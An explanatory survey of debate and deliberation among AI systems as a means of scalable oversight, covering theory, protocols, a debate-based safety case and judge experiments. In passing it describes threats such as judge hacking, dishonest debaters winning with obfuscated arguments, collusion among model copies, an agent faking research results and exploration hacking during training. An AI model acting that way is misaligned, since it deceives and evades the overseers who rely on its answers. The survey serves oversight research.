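# Debate and deliberation among AI systems as a means of human oversight

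## What is proposed when AI systems are asked to debate or deliberate?

Debate and deliberation among AI systems are proposed methods for supervising AI. In a debate, AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which answer is right. In a deliberation, the systems may change their positions and try to reach a shared answer. Both methods rest on the hope that a person who cannot check an AI system's work alone may be able to do so if a second system looks for faults in it.

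The systems are mostly language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing, their training data. Developers then train a model further to answer questions and follow instructions, often by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can recognize a good answer.

### The supervision problem

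*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks where human raters do not know the right answer. It orders tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn that task by imitation. Hardly anyone could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one, so a system can learn from people's judgments. A person cannot judge some harder tasks even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle or the argument too long. One example is a proof of several thousand pages in a field of mathematics that the judge has never encountered.

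They proposed that a second system point out flaws in such work. An alleged flaw may be spurious, so the first system can respond, and the two take turns until the judge has enough to decide. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before jurors, who know less than either expert but may still be able to tell which one has the better argument.

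Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the idea grew out of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. Language models of 2018 were too weak to hold an argument, so the three researchers tried the scheme on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and debated which digit it showed, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The judge named the right digit 88.9% of the time when each debater had to declare its digit in advance, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. The debaters' advantage in this test was that they had more information than the judge, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that it will reason better than the judge, which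 is harder to reproduce in an experiment.

Researchers now call the wider field scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, illustrates the problem with a new disease. Someone asks a language model which molecules are worth testing as drugs. The model might combine the literature better than any person could, but its answer is of little use if nobody can tell whether to trust it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe debate as the field's leading protocol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made debate a research agenda of its new alignment team in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

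### One disagreement, several formats

An AI system's overseer is the person or institution responsible for it, and someone else, or a model, can act as judge. For example, a hospital might oversee a diagnostic system while one of its doctors, or a model in the doctor's place, judges the exchanges. Irving and colleagues expected model judges to be common because human time is expensive, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. They reasoned that this model could be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

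In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave language models an exam question about whether a doctor could feel an enlarged submandibular gland (the salivary gland beneath the jaw) from inside the mouth, from outside, or both. Suppose that model A answers "only from outside", model B correctly answers "both", and the judge has never studied anatomy.

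In a debate with assigned sides, each model defends its answer to the end. Model A argues that the gland sits under the jaw, where it can be felt through the neck. Model B replies that part of the gland curls over the back edge of the muscle that forms the floor of the mouth, so it can also be felt from inside the mouth. After a fixed number of turns, the judge reads the transcript, the visible record of the exchange, and picks a winner. If the debate has gone well, the judge doesn't need general medical knowledge, because the models have narrowed the dispute to its crux, the specific claim that decides it. Here the crux is whether any of the gland lies above that muscle, which the judge can check in an anatomical atlas.

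In the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, debaters state their own answers rather than defend assigned ones. Both may give the same answer, and they compete under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The researchers assigned one honest and one lying debater only in their experiments, to see whether honesty would win. Bowman also assigns sides. When an audience member asked why the models could not follow peer review, in which an author defends a claim he believes and a reviewer probes it, Bowman replied that peer review relies on our confidence that people believe what they argue for, and that he did not want to assume this about a language model. He preferred to follow the example of a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

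His debaters learn from the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty. The judge should stay at 50% when neither side has made a complete case, even if one argued better. But a model may learn to earn this kind of reward without doing what the overseer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. When the model does this by exploiting the judge's mistakes or biases, it is called judge hacking.

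Irving and colleagues meant debate chiefly as a way to train models. They wrote that once training is over, a model can state its answer without a debate, so a hospital that bought such a model might never see a transcript. Bowman's judge, by contrast, reads the exchange to answer the question at hand.

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. If the consultant is model A, the muscle comes up only if the judge thinks to ask about it.

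A critic assesses another system's answer and may say that it is wrong but, unlike a debater, does not have to defend a rival answer. For example, Model A writes "only from outside", and the critic objects that this overlooks the part of the gland above the floor of the mouth. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write such critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

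In deliberation, unlike debate, no participant has to stick to a position. Model A may change its answer after reading the point about the muscle. Du and colleagues have several copies of one model answer separately, read each other's answers, and then write new ones, usually for two rounds. They call this "multiagent debate", which has caused some confusion because no judge picks a winner and every participant may change its answer.

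Jiang and colleagues add a judge. At each turn, their models look for the crux of their disagreement, reconsider, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. If one model starts out right and the other wrong, the exchange can end in three ways. Both may settle on the right answer. Both may settle on the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap; in the example, model B would adopt model A's answer. Or they may still disagree, and the judge must choose between them as in an ordinary debate. The scheme assumes the models broadly follow instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten their scheme as much as it threatens debate, so the scheme does not resolve Bowman's worry about motives.

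A panel can also vote without any discussion. With three models, two votes for "both" beat one for "only from outside". This takes little computation, but the judge learns only which answer is more common and gets no reason to believe it.

Finally, models can hold a discussion for people to read. Opper's *When two AIs disagree, what should ultimately determine which answer deserves support?* is a published discussion among six models on the question in its title. It includes a joint answer that all six supported, a counterpoint and each model's own response. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote that none of the others' arguments had changed its position, so its agreement, at least, did not come from the discussion. Readers have no verdict to give, so they depend on legibility, which is how far a person can follow and check what the systems say, do and mean.

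### Better answers and better supervision

These formats serve two aims that are easily confused. Du and colleagues wanted more accurate answers, and they contrasted their method, in which the models combine their answers, with the earlier scheme of Irving and colleagues, in which humans assess the debate.

The experiments used ChatGPT as it stood in early 2023. On a hundred arithmetic problems, one copy alone got 67.0% right, a majority vote of three copies got 69.0%, and three copies in discussion got 81.8%. On a hundred school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, and discussion's lead over voting was about the size of the error margins. At least on arithmetic, then, the gain from discussion came from more than counting votes. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

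None of this helps a supervisor judge when to trust the group. Suppose a panel of models answers 95 out of 100 medical questions correctly. A doctor who sees the final answers has better answers than before but can't tell which five are wrong. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, the copies sometimes agreed on a falsehood and affirmed it with confidence, which makes the doctor's task harder. A debate may also succeed without teaching the debaters anything, if the judge learns from it which of them to believe.

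Accuracy and oversight need different tests. A test of accuracy compares the group's answer with an answer key, while a test of oversight measures whether the judge is right more often after the exchange than before it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of what each judge believed before the debate, because otherwise a judge who already knew the answer would count as evidence that debate works.

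Both lines of work continue. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) is part of the work on accuracy. In it, small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss a question before they answer, and the group benefits from the discussion as long as its members come from different model families.

### What "trained on different data" can mean

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues planned to use self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did at chess and Go. The proposal does not require debaters with different training. Du and colleagues also used copies of the same model, except in one small trial that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 school mathematics problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 through discussion. This suggests that pairing different models may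 help, but 20 problems are too few to show how much of the gain came from the difference between them.

Different data can simply mean different texts, and some researchers have trained models only on old writing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930. A model with a 1913 cutoff was never trained on the word "penicillin", so no prompt will elicit it. The language can differ too. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from Polish texts written before 1918. These are models of the past, not candidates for oversight, but they show how much training text shapes what a model can do. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on the knowledge questions and Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, scored 20.3. Talkie scored higher on authenticity, 32.6 to 27.4.

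Two models can also start from the same training text and differ in later training. The version of Talkie with additional training to follow instructions scored 87.7 for "date fidelity" in the same test, against 54.4 for the version without it. Models can also learn from different private documents, such as the records of a children's hospital and those of a cancer clinic. Giving copies of one model different roles is a weaker way to make them differ, because the copies still have the same training. When Du and colleagues told copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on examination questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

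Proponents want the models to differ partly because they expect different models to have different blind spots. If model A and model B learned anatomy from the same faulty textbook, they will both repeat its error and no debate about it will start. Researchers use the term "error correlation" for the degree to which systems are wrong on the same questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers a first indication from models that review work for errors. Two sessions of one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions of two different models shared 37–46%. The overlap could also fall because one model reports more problems than another, and it remains disputed whether training on different data makes systems independent in any stronger sense. Proponents also want the models to have different knowledge, since a model trained on more surgical texts may have information about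 the muscle that the other lacks.

The third reason is that copies of one model may have learned the same aims in training, including some the overseer never intended. They could then collude in a debate, working together against the overseer's purpose. Systems trained differently by different makers would have less reason to protect one another.

The science-fiction writer David Brin bases his proposals on rivalry of this kind. His 2023 WIRED article, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, argues that people have only ever restrained the powerful by setting them against each other, lawyer against lawyer and company against company, and that we should restrain AI the same way. It proposes separate AI systems of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and rewards of memory or processing power for those that expose another's misconduct. Brin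 (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, added that rivalry is impossible among systems that one corporation or government controls. Brin (2026) still calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

Brin's proposal, like debate, assumes that AI systems are needed to catch other AI systems, but it gives people a different role. Irving and colleagues leave the verdict to a human and try to make the dispute simple enough for a human to settle. Brin expects AI systems to outpace human supervisors altogether and wants a system of mutual accountability that would keep working after that happens. He argues from historical analogy, while the others offer experiments. He expects some of the systems to cheat, but declines to say what court would hear their accusations against one another.

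## Why might an argument between AIs reveal what one answer hides?

A single answer doesn't reveal its alternatives or its flaws. Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on vacation. One system answers "Alaska", and the traveler can't tell whether somewhere better exists. A second system suggests Bali. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the second responds that expedited service takes only two weeks. The first system raised the passport problem, which the traveler hadn't considered, because it stood to gain from finding a problem with Bali.

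### The rules and what they assume

In the debate game, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1. If the first debater gets r, which could be the judge's confidence in its answer, the second gets 1 − r. A debater can raise its own reward only by lowering its opponent's, so it has an incentive to point out flaws in the opponent's case. In theory, the debaters also gain nothing by helping each other, although trained models might still do so.

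Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater that lies will face an opponent that can expose the lie, so it would have scored better by telling the truth. They hope that training then leads to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

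Debate depends on several conditions. The opponent must be able to find the flaw, so the debaters need roughly equal ability. Training must produce the best strategies, as it did for Go, and nobody has proved that it will for debate. The debaters must show genuine evidence, because they can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin. The judge must also get the last, simplest point right, which is doubtful if people believe what they want to believe.

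The judge must also rule against a debater that changes its answer or whose opponent refutes one of its points, even if its other points stand. If the first system had said "Wait, no, Hawaii!", it should have lost, even if Hawaii is the best choice. Irving and colleagues concede that people may find this rule unintuitive, but it keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows one branch. If both debaters are strong, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching one game.

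### Checking 1,024 numbers by looking at one

Suppose a company's accounts list 1,024 payments and the judge has time to look up only one. Debater A claims they total $51,207. The true total is $51,200, and debater B disputes A's figure.

A must now give a total for each half of the list. The true totals are $25,900 and $25,300, but A's figures have to add up to $51,207, so at least one of them must be wrong. A gives $25,900 and $25,307, and B picks the second half. A splits those 512 payments into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and B again picks a group with a wrong total. The disputed group shrinks to 128 payments, then 64, and so on. After ten steps, A is defending a claim about a single payment, say that it was $58. The judge looks it up, finds that it was $51, and B wins.

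The judge has done one look-up and ten additions, each to check that a pair of figures matched the total above it. Doubling the list adds one addition, so a list of about a million payments would take twenty. If A had told the truth from the start, it could have given correct half-totals throughout, and B would have had no error to find. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number.

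The judge has little work to do because B has already added up the payments itself. Without doing that, B would not know which half to pick. If a single payment was wrong and B had to guess, it would need to guess right ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory different problems require. A problem counts as manageable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. These problems form the class P, and a judge can settle them alone. If a system supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, as with a sudoku.

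In a debate with one reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection?" Each extra turn allows a more complicated question. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is one of these problems, provided the rules limit the number of moves.

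The researchers call this an analogy. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm.

An older result is that a single powerful system can also convince a limited verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why this doesn't make the second debater redundant. The older method needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, which human judgment lacks. We can ask people whether a contract clause is fair, but we can't inspect the procedure they use to decide. When a problem depends on a "black box" of this kind, the debate theorem still holds but the single-system theorem doesn't.

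### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which had turned up in experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with her example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes.

Debater A claims that a large number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false. To win, B must pick a range that contains a factor, but factoring such numbers is so hard that a widely used encryption system depends on the difficulty. B guesses, A divides that range again, and the debate most likely ends on a number that is not a factor.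 The judge then rules for A, even though both debaters know that A's argument contains a flaw that neither can locate.

This is an obfuscated argument, and it breaks the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Letting B win by saying "there is a mistake in there somewhere" would not help, because B could say the same about any long, honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which nobody has found an error.

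### Writing out every step

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both need only limited resources. In the simplest form, A writes out its whole argument, B names one step it says is wrong, and a human checks that step. With the payments, A would write down the running total after each payment, and B would name the line where the total goes wrong. B doesn't have to guess, because it can check the lines one by one.

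"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win a debate with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task. One intended use is drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having an expert read every draft during training would be far too expensive. With debate, a person would read only the few sentences in dispute.

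Human judgments vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and is told to exclude any with clear methodological flaws. It excludes one, estimating that three-quarters of people would call that study flawed. If B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters. This works well only if small shifts in people's judgments don't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. If changing every judgment's probability by one percentage point can move the conclusion by at most K points, the number of human judgments required grows with K squared. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

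The method requires A to be able to write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. This rules out the prime-number trick, because a list of every possible factor of a huge number is too long to write down. It also excludes honest systems whose reasons don't fit into a checkable text. The paper also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and acknowledges that this may overestimate their ability.

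### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate restores the shortcut. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimate with a human judgment. The prover receives a larger reward for correctly pointing out larger errors, including inconsistencies between rounds, and the estimator loses the same amount.

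If the prime-number trick uses ten ranges and one contains a factor, the estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If the prover tries the same trick at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so it gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that even it can't find.

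Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover in this protocol can come out ahead against any estimator if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low while using not much more computing power than the prover. This second result requires arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time, because the computing power the estimator needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims.

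Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the conclusion is certain to be wrong. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. The suggested alternative for mathematics is to ask for computer-checked proofs.

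The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's best strategy also depends on what the prover does, which may complicate training. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

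*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to train language models with this protocol, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed from its starting point, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. But their models were small (1 to 8 billion parameters), their debates were shallow, and the largest model completed only 120 rounds of training. Models that can't break a claim into sensible parts are a poor test of rules for judging those parts. Guan and Hou say that they have not refuted the theory, and they did not test for obfuscated arguments.

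### A limit that better rules cannot remove

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger guarantee from simpler rules. Debater A breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If B can then show that the argument is too fragile, A loses. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

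In one example, A says that most of 99 papers support some claim. Suppose A says that 66 do. If there is really no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so A has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If B checks one of the 66 at random, it has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper. Eleven such checks would find at least one about 96% of the time. B doesn't need to know in advance which papers are misreported, so it doesn't matter whether A has hidden them well. If A had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, and B might have to check all 50. B can object that such an argument is too fragile.

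Here the guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But when an argument has several levels, the chances of catching a lie at each level are multiplied together. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches the lie one time in 64. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgment as a black box. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of obfuscation in fragile arguments. Either the honest debater needs a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, or researchers need to know more about how people reach their judgments.

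An argument that can withstand a few errors may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two models will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They show that a single system can prove the result of a calculation to a verifier who checks only a few human judgments, as long as the result would hold even if a small share of judgments were wrong. Their method requires everyone to agree on the exact calculation beforehand, whereas debaters can decide how to break a claim down as they go. Debate's theoretical advantage is therefore narrower than it seemed in 2018, and lies mainly in open-ended questions.

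### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge must read to decide correctly. They find that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

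The proof again has A write out every step of a calculation and B point to one. The judge reads which step B chose, A's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of s elementary steps, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The number can't be much lower, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

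This is not a measure of time, despite the paper's title, because one bit may record a number anyone can look up or the answer to a question an expert would ponder for a week. The transcript can also be as long as the whole calculation, even though the judge reads little of it. The debaters in this model are all-powerful, so B always finds the error and obfuscation never arises.

The count also leaves out mistakes by the judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes them, in a setting where a person questions a single model. Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but it also adds a chance of rejecting a true one by mistake. If the model always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives ten checks is only about 60%. Breaking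 an argument into smaller pieces therefore helps only if the pieces are easy enough to check to outweigh the risk of error from the extra checks.

### From a theorem to a case for safety

Even a perfect debate protocol would not show that a particular AI system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out what else a company would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a company uses an AI agent to do AI research, and the agent is somewhat better at it than the company's human researchers. The company worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in an offline data center for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data center.

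The first of the argument's four premises is that training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can. Researchers can prove mathematically that good strategies exist and are computationally feasible, and can measure whether training has stopped producing improvements. But the agent may have stopped improving because of exploration hacking, in which it avoids certain strategies during training, such as counterarguments it is hiding from people, so that training won't reinforce them. The researchers who make this argument have ideas for ruling out exploration hacking but no reliable method, and they call this a major gap.

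The second premise is that an agent that debates well gives correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare the real debate with an imaginary one that follows every argument and counterargument to the end, with a person, or a model of one, judging each line. They would need a proof that the two give nearly the same results, which obfuscated arguments could undermine. They would also need largely empirical evidence that the imaginary debate reaches the truth. People's judgments must not be systematically wrong, which researchers could test with trial debates on questions with known answers. A model that stands in for human judges must imitate them faithfully. Real research questions must also have stable arguments, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank. Debate may not work at all for some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising.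 A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice.

The third premise is that the agent does not become less honest once it is in use. The company would keep running debates about the agent's real work and retraining the agent on the results. The company can check whether it is doing this often enough and for every copy of the agent.

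The last premise is that the company can tolerate occasional errors. The company would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage requires, then calculate how likely the agent is to take that many before the next reset. The calculation is simple, but the estimate depends on experts thinking of the right threats. The premise fails wherever a single mistake could be disastrous, so the argument excludes those settings.

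Mathematics can therefore support parts of the first two premises, and work by Li and colleagues has strengthened that support since the sketch appeared. The rest of the argument depends on experiments, engineering and judgments about threats. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to safety cases for AI alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but according to the paper, AI researchers have mostly used them to justify systems they have already built. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued retraining as well as the decision to deploy.

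## Does debate help human and AI judges reach the right answer?

In the first experiments with debates in ordinary language, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for one or two turns over hard questions about long passages, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Language models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task and found a clear advantage over an unaided judge only where the debaters could read a text that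 the judge could not.

### Why a hidden text favors debate

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, only the debaters' quotations from it, and a software tool marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after questioning a single consultant and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

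A judge who hasn't read the story starts out close to guessing, so almost any relevant passage helps. The judge can also trust passages quoted with the quotation tool, even when the debater is arguing for a wrong answer. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and one debater quotes his complaint about the food. The other debater has read the same story and can quote the next page, where the engine fails. The judge needs no special skill to choose between them. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer would have left out the engine failure. Zhang and colleagues note that many judge errors in the 2023 experiments happened because a human consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

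As in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters had more information than the judge, not better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and other fields where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model. When the judge was weaker but not too weak, debate worked only slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, or no better. Even on the reading tasks, the judge did better when shown the article than when shown a debate about it.

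Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat in this kind of experiment. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. To make the comparison fairer, Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. The judge then believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a matching form of debate, one debater chose its answer and an opponent argued for the other. The judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice than with the consultant, and only slightly worse at recognizing a right one.

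When Khan and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller.

### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates in which one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic decides for itself whether the solution is right and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers hid nothing from the judge and did not force any model to argue for a falsehood. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution but there is no critic. The researchers used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles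 from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate improved the score for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. On the puzzles, the gain was 14.0 points (hundredths of macro-F1) with Google's Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.7 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. On the programming problems, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B gained 14.0 points when judging the larger Qwen3.5-122B, or 7.3 when the researchers gave it simpler instructions. All of these gains were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.003). Debate showed no effect on the programming problems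 for a smaller Qwen pair or OpenAI's gpt-oss models, although the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. If the verdicts are used as rewards in training, approving a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning. Extra computation alone did not explain the gain. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not significantly improve results with the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller Qwen judge worse.

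Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) updated their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June, adding three pairings on contest mathematics. Five of the eight pairings did better with debate than with consultancy. The table gives the macro-F1 scores in four conditions.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
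| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
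| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The count of five overstates how well debate did in mathematics. All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defense than after reading the solution alone, so consultancy was a weak baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate, and 0.750 with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than in both conditions without a critic. Grading by final answers also still does not reveal when a critic approves a correct number without checking the step it depends on, which is why the original paper left out mathematics.

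A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 merely by rejecting solutions more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that random verdicts with the same approval rates would produce a gap of about 1 point on the programming problems, where the larger Qwen pair's actual gap was 14. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in all five pairings, but by less: about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics. The reader also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, so the setup resembles an assisted grader more than a debate. The researchers agreed and said they want to test the adversarial version too.

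In the original five pairings, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic was ahead by just 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair. The judge also had to check the critic's claims, for instance by working through an input that the critic said would make a program fail. In a review of transcripts, the judges that gained from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts on debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. In every pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it is unclear from these five pairings whether either condition alone would be enough.

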